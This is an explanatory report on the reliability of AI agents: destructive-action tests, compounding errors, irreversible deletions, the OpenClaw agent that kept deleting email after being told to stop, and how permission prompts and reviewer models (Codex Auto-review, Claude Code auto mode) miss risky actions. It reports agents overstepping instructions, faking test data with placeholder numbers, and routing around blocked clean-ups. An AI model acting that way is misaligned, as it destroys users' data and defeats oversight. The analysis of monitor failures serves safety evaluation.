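OpenAI introduced a test of destructive actions with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, to check whether training with the simulated user had worked. The model has to complete a task without overwriting changes and data that belong to the user. OpenAI plants these in the workspace so that they get in the model's way. Higher scores are better, and the April and July 2026 system cards give these:

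| Model | April card | July card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 |

GPT-5.6 brought no further improvement. If the score is read as a success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to protect the user's changes in about one test in six, compared with about one in eight for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt for earlier models, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training alone, hoping to make the model more autonomous. OpenAI also scored whether the model both finished the task correctly and spared the user's work. On that measure GPT-5.5 and Sol tied at 0.44, while the cheaper Terra and Luna reached 0.37 and 0.32. The planted conflicts make the test much harder than ordinary work, so these figures don't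 show how often accidents happen in everyday use.

An agent that does well on one task can do badly on a similar one, as a harder version of the test shows. In this version, the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 on the simpler test, preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases and undid its own changes perfectly in 1%. GPT-5.5 did much better, undoing its own changes perfectly in 52% of cases, but it still damaged the user's work in 43%.

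For Astra, OpenAI reported results from a different test, set in workplace applications such as email and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task had a safe solution. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol, 2.4% for both Terra and Luna, and 0.0% for Astra. OpenAI then repeated the test with its products' default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. The rate was 0.0% for all four models.

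Sol was also the model behind July's home-directory deletions. The 0.0% is compatible with those deletions because they came from shell commands, while this test involved office applications. The older test would not have caught the problem either, because it checked for overwritten edits in a workspace, not for a variable that pointed to the wrong folder. Anyone who took the 0.0% as a forecast for Codex on their own laptop would have been badly misled. The Astra figures date from September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of these reports, lists later updates for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

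### Right once and right every time

A rate averaged over many tasks also doesn't show whether a model that can do something does it every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details like names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

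The scoring shows how much depends on the definition of success. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs. Its score for a single try is 5/6, or 83%. If four of the six runs are picked at random, at least one is certain to be correct, so on the measure "can it do this at all?" the model scores 100%. The chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score in the study requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all. The table gives some of the results at the highest reasoning effort tested:

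| Model | Single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by under seven percentage points on single tries and by 29 points on the strict measure. Refusals explain a small part of the larger gap. If the researchers had counted Opus's refusals and other non-answers as correct, its strict score would have been 67.4%. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still gets 94.9% on single tries, but its strict score falls to 74.3%.

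Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the average shortfall to questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half to questions that it got wrong in only some. Sampling can explain, at most, the errors that varied between runs. The consistent errors look more like the problem of unfamiliar computers, where some detail of the situation makes the model fail every time.

Such details can be hard to spot. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly in every run. Three successful clean-ups may likewise be weak evidence that an agent will handle a fourth folder with a slightly different layout. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although a manual check had found its logic consistent and its answer unambiguous. In 8% of wrong answers,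 the model solved a well-known version of the puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. Claude Opus 5 may have made a comparable mistake with the unfamiliar path in the backup accident.

These percentages can't be assumed to apply to shell commands. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little bearing on an agent deleting files. On families of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because its human volunteers answered each question only once. They averaged 90.8% on the original question of each family, and someone with that accuracy on sixteen independent questions would get all of them right only about 21% of the time.

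## How small errors grow over a long run

An agent on a long job has to get hundreds of steps right in a row, and unlike separate quiz questions, its steps affect each other.

Suppose an agent tidying a project folder lists the contents at step 3 and writes that `tmp_data` is left over from an old test. At step 9 it edits a script so that the script no longer reads from `tmp_data`, and at step 14 it deletes `tmp_data`. At step 20 a test fails because the measurements from that folder are missing, so the agent writes a file of placeholder numbers, and the test passes. Each later step is sensible if the guess at step 3 was right.

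The guess stayed in the prompt, which the model rereads before each action, and nothing there distinguished it from facts the agent had checked. The agent also changed the disk by acting on the guess. A new listing after step 14 shows no `tmp_data`, and the tests pass after step 20, so an agent that looked again would find results consistent with its mistake.

### The simple model

Suppose each step has the same probability *p* of going wrong, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing *n* steps is then:

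success = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps to show that small gains in accuracy can let an agent complete much longer jobs. An agent with an error rate of *p* per step has an even chance of completing about 0.69/*p* steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. That improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it gives the agent the same chance of completing a job ten times as long.

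### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in March 2023 to argue that current language models are "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun's slides, which PPC Land quotes, take *e* as the probability that a token leads out of the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In a thread reposted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. On his assumptions, *e* would have to be about 1 in 144,000 for an answer of 100,000 tokens to have an even chance of being correct.

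Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that *e* is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

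Because each token depends on the ones before it, a model that has started a correct sentence will usually finish it consistently, so many of its tokens carry almost no risk of error. The same dependence can also prolong an error, because a model that has started from a false premise will often stay consistent with it.

For agents, the most important assumption is that errors cannot be repaired. It is part of LeCun's definition of *e*, because a token that leaves the set of correct answers has no correct continuation. That is reasonable if every word of the answer has to be right. But an agent can open the wrong file, notice, close it and still leave the folder tidy.

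Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Let *e* now be the chance that a step takes the agent off track, and *r* the chance that a step brings it back. In a long run, the agent is on track about *r*/(*r* + *e*) of the time. If *e* is 1% and *r* is 30%, a made-up figure, the agent has a 97% chance of being on track at step 100, compared with 37% under LeCun's formula. Miranda reports no results on which model fits real systems better. LeCun's conclusion has held up poorly, though, since autoregressive models now complete software jobs that take people days.

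### How often agents repair their own mistakes

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) directly measured how agents recover from errors. They collected 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. In one case, an agent looking for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that.

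The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or about 52%. They recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. Both models are old, so current agents may well do better.

If an agent repairs a share *c* of its errors, only *p*(1 − *c*) of its steps do lasting harm, so this value replaces *p* in the formula. With *p* = 1%, *c* = 55% and 100 steps, recovery raises the chance of success from 37% to 64%. The chance still falls toward zero as the run gets longer.

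Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18% of runs where they recovered from some, and 21% of runs where they recovered from none. Task difficulty may partly explain the low rate for partial recovery, because those runs must contain at least two errors.

To recover, an agent also needs a sign that something is wrong. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, but that they lost track of details when no error message prompted them. An agent may miss a mistaken `rm -rf` for the same reason, since the command produces no error message when it succeeds.

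### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple formula can also overestimate success, because one mistake may make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

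To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models handled long text better but were still susceptible to the planted mistakes.

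Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which are that the models' training rewards success at the task and that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Current agents generally use thinking models, so this form of self-conditioning may affect them little. However, the errors in this test were wrong totals, which change nothing outside the conversation, while an agent that deletes a folder can't restore it by reasoning afresh.

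*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed up with a simpler task, in which models added one to a counter and wrote down the result at each step. Models kept the count correctly where they had failed to keep a running total, though inserted blocks of text disrupted the count.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer job. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned on, worked through 100 chains of arithmetic eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost twice as much accuracy, about 32 percentage points, when Zhao extended a chain from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt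 explained the largest part of the loss in both models. Thinking may therefore protect a model from the effects of its earlier mistakes without preventing the errors that come with a longer job.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call right after it fails, cites an analysis of real software repairs in which an earlier failure in the context made errors 7.1 times as likely. If that ratio held for single steps, a 1% error rate would rise to 7.1% after the first mistake, and the chance of completing the next ten steps without an error would fall from 90% to 48%.

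### What the measured task lengths show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives agents more realistic tasks in programming, machine learning and security, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human-expert time, at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended.

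In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that METR's early results could be explained by a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own. Ord took that as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

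He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change during a task:

success at length *t* = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people.

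The value of *k* makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves give these task lengths:

| Chance of success | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 25% | 80 hours | 127 hours |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-hazard curve, and its 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed 99% of the time, is about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at that level of reliability are very uncertain.

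Zhao argues that such curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, because the short and long tasks are different tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%, the average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard among the remaining runs is about 1.5%, although no task has become safer. Ord himself had raised this possibility in 2025. METR's data contain such differences in difficulty. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also describes an anonymous analysis that used repeated runs to correct for these differences and found a rising hazard, though it depends on an assumption that those data can't test.

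The horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added longer tasks and reported its newest measurements in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to press coverage of that report, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

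The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

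AI agents may be less reliable in everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons the companies saw in their own work. Models also did worse on METR's new tasks that call for judgement. When they had to design tests of AI systems, for example, METR's staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Deciding which old folders a user still needs also takes judgement, and no automatic check can confirm that the decision is right.

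METR's success rate is also a poor measure of accidents. Most failed runs leave the work unfinished and waste some of the user's time. A run that finishes the work but deletes an unrelated folder could count as a success, because the check examines only the task's result.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A recoverable error takes time to fix. If an agent moves a draft to the wrong folder, the agent or the user can move it back. An action is irreversible if it can't be undone with what remains afterwards. Deleting or overwriting the only copy of a file is irreversible, and so is sending a private document to a stranger. A snapshot taken beforehand can make some of these actions recoverable.

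The calculation for irreversible mistakes leaves out the agent's recovery rate, because noticing such a mistake does not reverse it. Duan and colleagues counted an error as resolved if the agent found another valid way to reach its goal. By that standard, deleting a file would count as a resolved error if the agent finished the job without it.

If each action has a probability *q* of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in *N* actions is:

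1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

An agent that takes 500 actions on each of 250 working days takes 125,000 in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance *q* of an action causing a disaster is 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is then 1 − 0.99999¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 71%.

| Illustrative *q* per action | At least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 1 million | 12% |
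| 1 in 10 million | 1.2% |

An agent that was wrong once in 100,000 actions would seem almost perfect to its user, but it would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster within about 139 working days. To bring the yearly risk of a disaster down to 1%, the error rate *q* would have to be about 1 in 12 million actions.

The formula again assumes that every action carries the same independent risk. In practice only a few actions are dangerous, since most, such as reading a file, can't delete anything. That alone changes the result little if *q* is the average over all actions. Differences between computers matter more. If half of all users had no risk and the other half had twice the average risk per action, the share of users with a disaster in a year would fall from 71% to 46%, but each user in the higher-risk half would have a 92% chance of one.

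### Repairs that make the damage worse

An agent that notices a mistake usually tries to fix it, and the fix may rest on the same false belief as the mistake. Claude Opus 5's misplaced backup did no harm until the agent tried to remove it. Commands that undo work also tend to affect many files at once. For example, `git restore .` discards unstaged edits to every file that git tracks in the current folder. An agent that runs it to reverse one bad edit can also erase edits that the user had not yet saved in git.

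An agent that tries to repair a deletion can make the lost files harder to recover. The contents of a file deleted with `rm` often remain on the disk until new data overwrites them, and recovery software can sometimes retrieve them. Many solid-state drives, however, clear the space soon after the deletion. If the agent downloads recovery tools or reinstalls packages, it writes new data to the same disk, possibly over the lost files. It may also recreate a missing file from what it has read. If the new version looks right but differs in places, the user may not discover the loss until the last good backup has expired.

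### Instructions lost in a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When a long run approaches the limit, the agent program replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. According to her post, which Willison republished, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same setup had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

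In the screenshots, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, tells it at 6:01 not to do that, and writes "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continues, and its commands include a note to keep looping until everything old is gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there. Ending the program stops the loop regardless of what the model would have done next, whereas a chat message is only more text that the model may act on or ignore.

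Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) says it deleted over 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own explanation is plausible because the instruction worked until the inbox became too big, but she was not sure the explanation was complete. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in text files. When someone suggested that these had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted every such line she could find and might have missed one (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

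A summary can easily omit a prohibition. The task comes up at every step, while the prohibition may appear only once, near the beginning, and leave no trace in the log as long as the agent obeys it. If each compaction had a 95% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Users can reduce this risk by putting the limit in a file that the program adds to every prompt, so that it doesn't depend on the summary. An account permission that lets the agent read mail but not delete it works even if the summary omits the instruction.

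### Mistakes passed between sub-agents

A main agent usually gives a sub-agent a short brief and receives a short report. Both are summaries, so a condition such as "don't delete anything yet" can disappear, as it can in compaction. A report that a folder contains only temporary files reads the same whether the sub-agent opened the files or just saw their names. If the main agent relies on ten such reports and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 82%.

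The agent that does the damage may therefore be following its instructions correctly. The sub-agent that deleted Joey Kudish's files had received a bad path, whereas Matt Shumer's sub-agent made the error itself.

Sub-agents also have the advantage of starting with a fresh context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, so a sub-agent that never sees the main agent's mistakes may be less likely to add to them. It can also check the disk for itself, if its instructions leave open whether the main agent is right. A sub-agent told to "delete the scratch folder at this path" has less reason to look inside first than one asked to find out whether the folder is still in use.

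Using several sub-agents at once also increases the number of actions. Ten sub-agents, each taking 500 actions a day, take 1.25 million in a working year. Even if *q* were only 1 in a million, the chance of at least one irreversible disaster would be back at 71%.

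## Approval by the user and review by a second model

An agent program can pause for a check before it takes an action. At first, the user always did this check by answering a permission prompt. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added the option of having a second model do it.

### What the user has to judge

Programs differ in when they ask for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the default for most users until August 2026, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's Codex normally asks only when a command needs to go beyond its sandbox. Under a stricter policy, it asks before any command outside a trusted set, and under the `never` policy it doesn't ask at all.

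The approval prompt usually shows the command on a single line and lets the user allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agent products ask for approval and finds that this kind of prompt, the most common, gives the user the least information.

Anthropic gives an example that it would not expect an office worker to judge:

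`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

This line deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders. `find` starts searching in the current folder, written `.`, and the next part limits the search to names ending in `.tmp`. `-exec` runs `rm` on each match, with `{}` standing for the file's path and `\;` marking the end of the `rm` command.

Someone who can read all of that still doesn't know whether to approve the command, because it shows neither the current folder nor the files that match. It is harmless in a scratch folder, but in the home directory it reaches files belonging to many other programs, some of which keep recovery copies of unsaved work in `.tmp` files. A careful user would first run the line without the `-exec` part, so that it only lists the matches.

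*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted uninformative prompts among the causes in 31. Short commands can be as hard to judge as long ones. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so someone who read every prompt closely might approve just as many, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but a plan is easier to understand than a command, and people may reject one because they prefer another approach.

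Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone on a home laptop. The decline looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with.

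Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

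Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, and describes the increase in interruptions as small. A user who is watching can step in to correct an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but can do little about a deletion that finishes in seconds.

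### How prompts lead people to switch them off

If an agent takes 500 actions a day and the user needs ten seconds to approve or reject each one, the user spends about 83 minutes a day on approvals. The agent also has to wait for each decision, so it can't finish a long job overnight.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how Codex users respond. Some approve commands they don't understand. Some switch to full-access mode, the usual setting in July's home-directory deletions. Others write rules that let through every command with a certain beginning, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed everything that began with `python`. Such a rule would allow this invented command, which deletes the home directory of a user called Ana without mentioning `rm`:

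`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/Users/ana')"`

Rules like this are common in Claude Code too. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had created a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or deadlines, so a program shouldn't assume from them that the user wants to approve the same thing in future.

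Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. One user turned off delete protection in Cursor so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to replace the user's approval with a second model's. Codex still works inside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when a command needs more access:

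1. Codex asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
2. The program sends the request to a separate reviewing agent. This reviewer gets a shortened record of the session, with the user's messages, Codex's commands and their output, but without Codex's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer considers the risk and what the user asked for, then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.
4. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user, and its instructions forbid reaching the same result by a workaround.
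5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the program stops the turn.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review, and the other 720 needed to run outside it. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

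These numbers measure convenience, and don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or whether the seven refusals were right. Nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, even though the sandbox allows deletions in the workspace.

To measure safety, OpenAI created synthetic examples of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for or allowed. They included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. This is its recall, the share of dangerous actions that a check catches.

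### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode works with or without a sandbox. The user's rules apply first, except very broad ones, such as those for Python, which Anthropic sets aside. Actions that still need review go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block, and the output because it may contain prompt injection. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the ID or guessed it.

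The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its staff, and misses on 52 real overeager actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

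The second stage makes the classifier miss more risky actions, but the trade-off is worthwhile because such actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them risky. The first stage alone would miss about seven risky actions and block about 8,500 harmless ones. With both stages, the classifier would miss 17 and block about 400. The second stage therefore adds ten misses but prevents about 8,100 false alarms, which would soon drive users back to bypass mode.

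In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

Hermes sends commands that match its list of dangerous patterns to a second model, which approves those with low risk, refuses the clearly dangerous ones and refers doubtful cases to the user. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command, according to Nous Research.

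### Comparing the miss rates

With 90.3% recall, OpenAI's reviewer misses 97 of every 1,000 risky actions. Anthropic's classifier misses 17%, or 170 of every 1,000, and blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or four of every 1,000. OpenAI's closest figure to this false-alarm rate is Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate for real requests to leave the sandbox, which means at most nine in 1,000 were false alarms.

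Auto-review's lower number of misses doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. OpenAI generated the risky actions for its test, while Anthropic collected real ones that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The two reviewers also review different actions, since Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. The sample of 52 cases is also small, so about nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

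In newer results from Anthropic, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) from the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have caught 943. In a separate trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

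Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work.

### When the request is ambiguous

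An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), found a much higher miss rate on 128 tasks whose requests deliberately left some limits unstated. Auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which bypassed the classifier. When a clean-up command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded what existed.

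In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of both products on the same tasks in November. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% of the permitted ones. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these results can't be used to rank the products either.

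| Test | Who reviewed | Misses per 1,000 risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review | 97 |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | Auto mode | 170 |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Auto mode | 110 |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | Paid testers | 864 |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto mode | 810 |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto mode | 542 |
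| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto-review | 929 |

The reviewers did badly on these tasks mainly because they lacked information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the deletion of files belonging to that user, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands. A stronger model didn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's review requests to both GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna, Sol approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions and Luna approved 77. The user would often know the missing rule, but has to read the approval prompt closely enough to apply it.

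Yang and colleagues then added to each request a statement of which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell to 8% and Codex's to between 20% and 26%, and both blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents in all three products repeated the tasks with these statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements were complete because the researchers had taken them from the answer key, so a sentence that a user writes in a hurry would probably help less.

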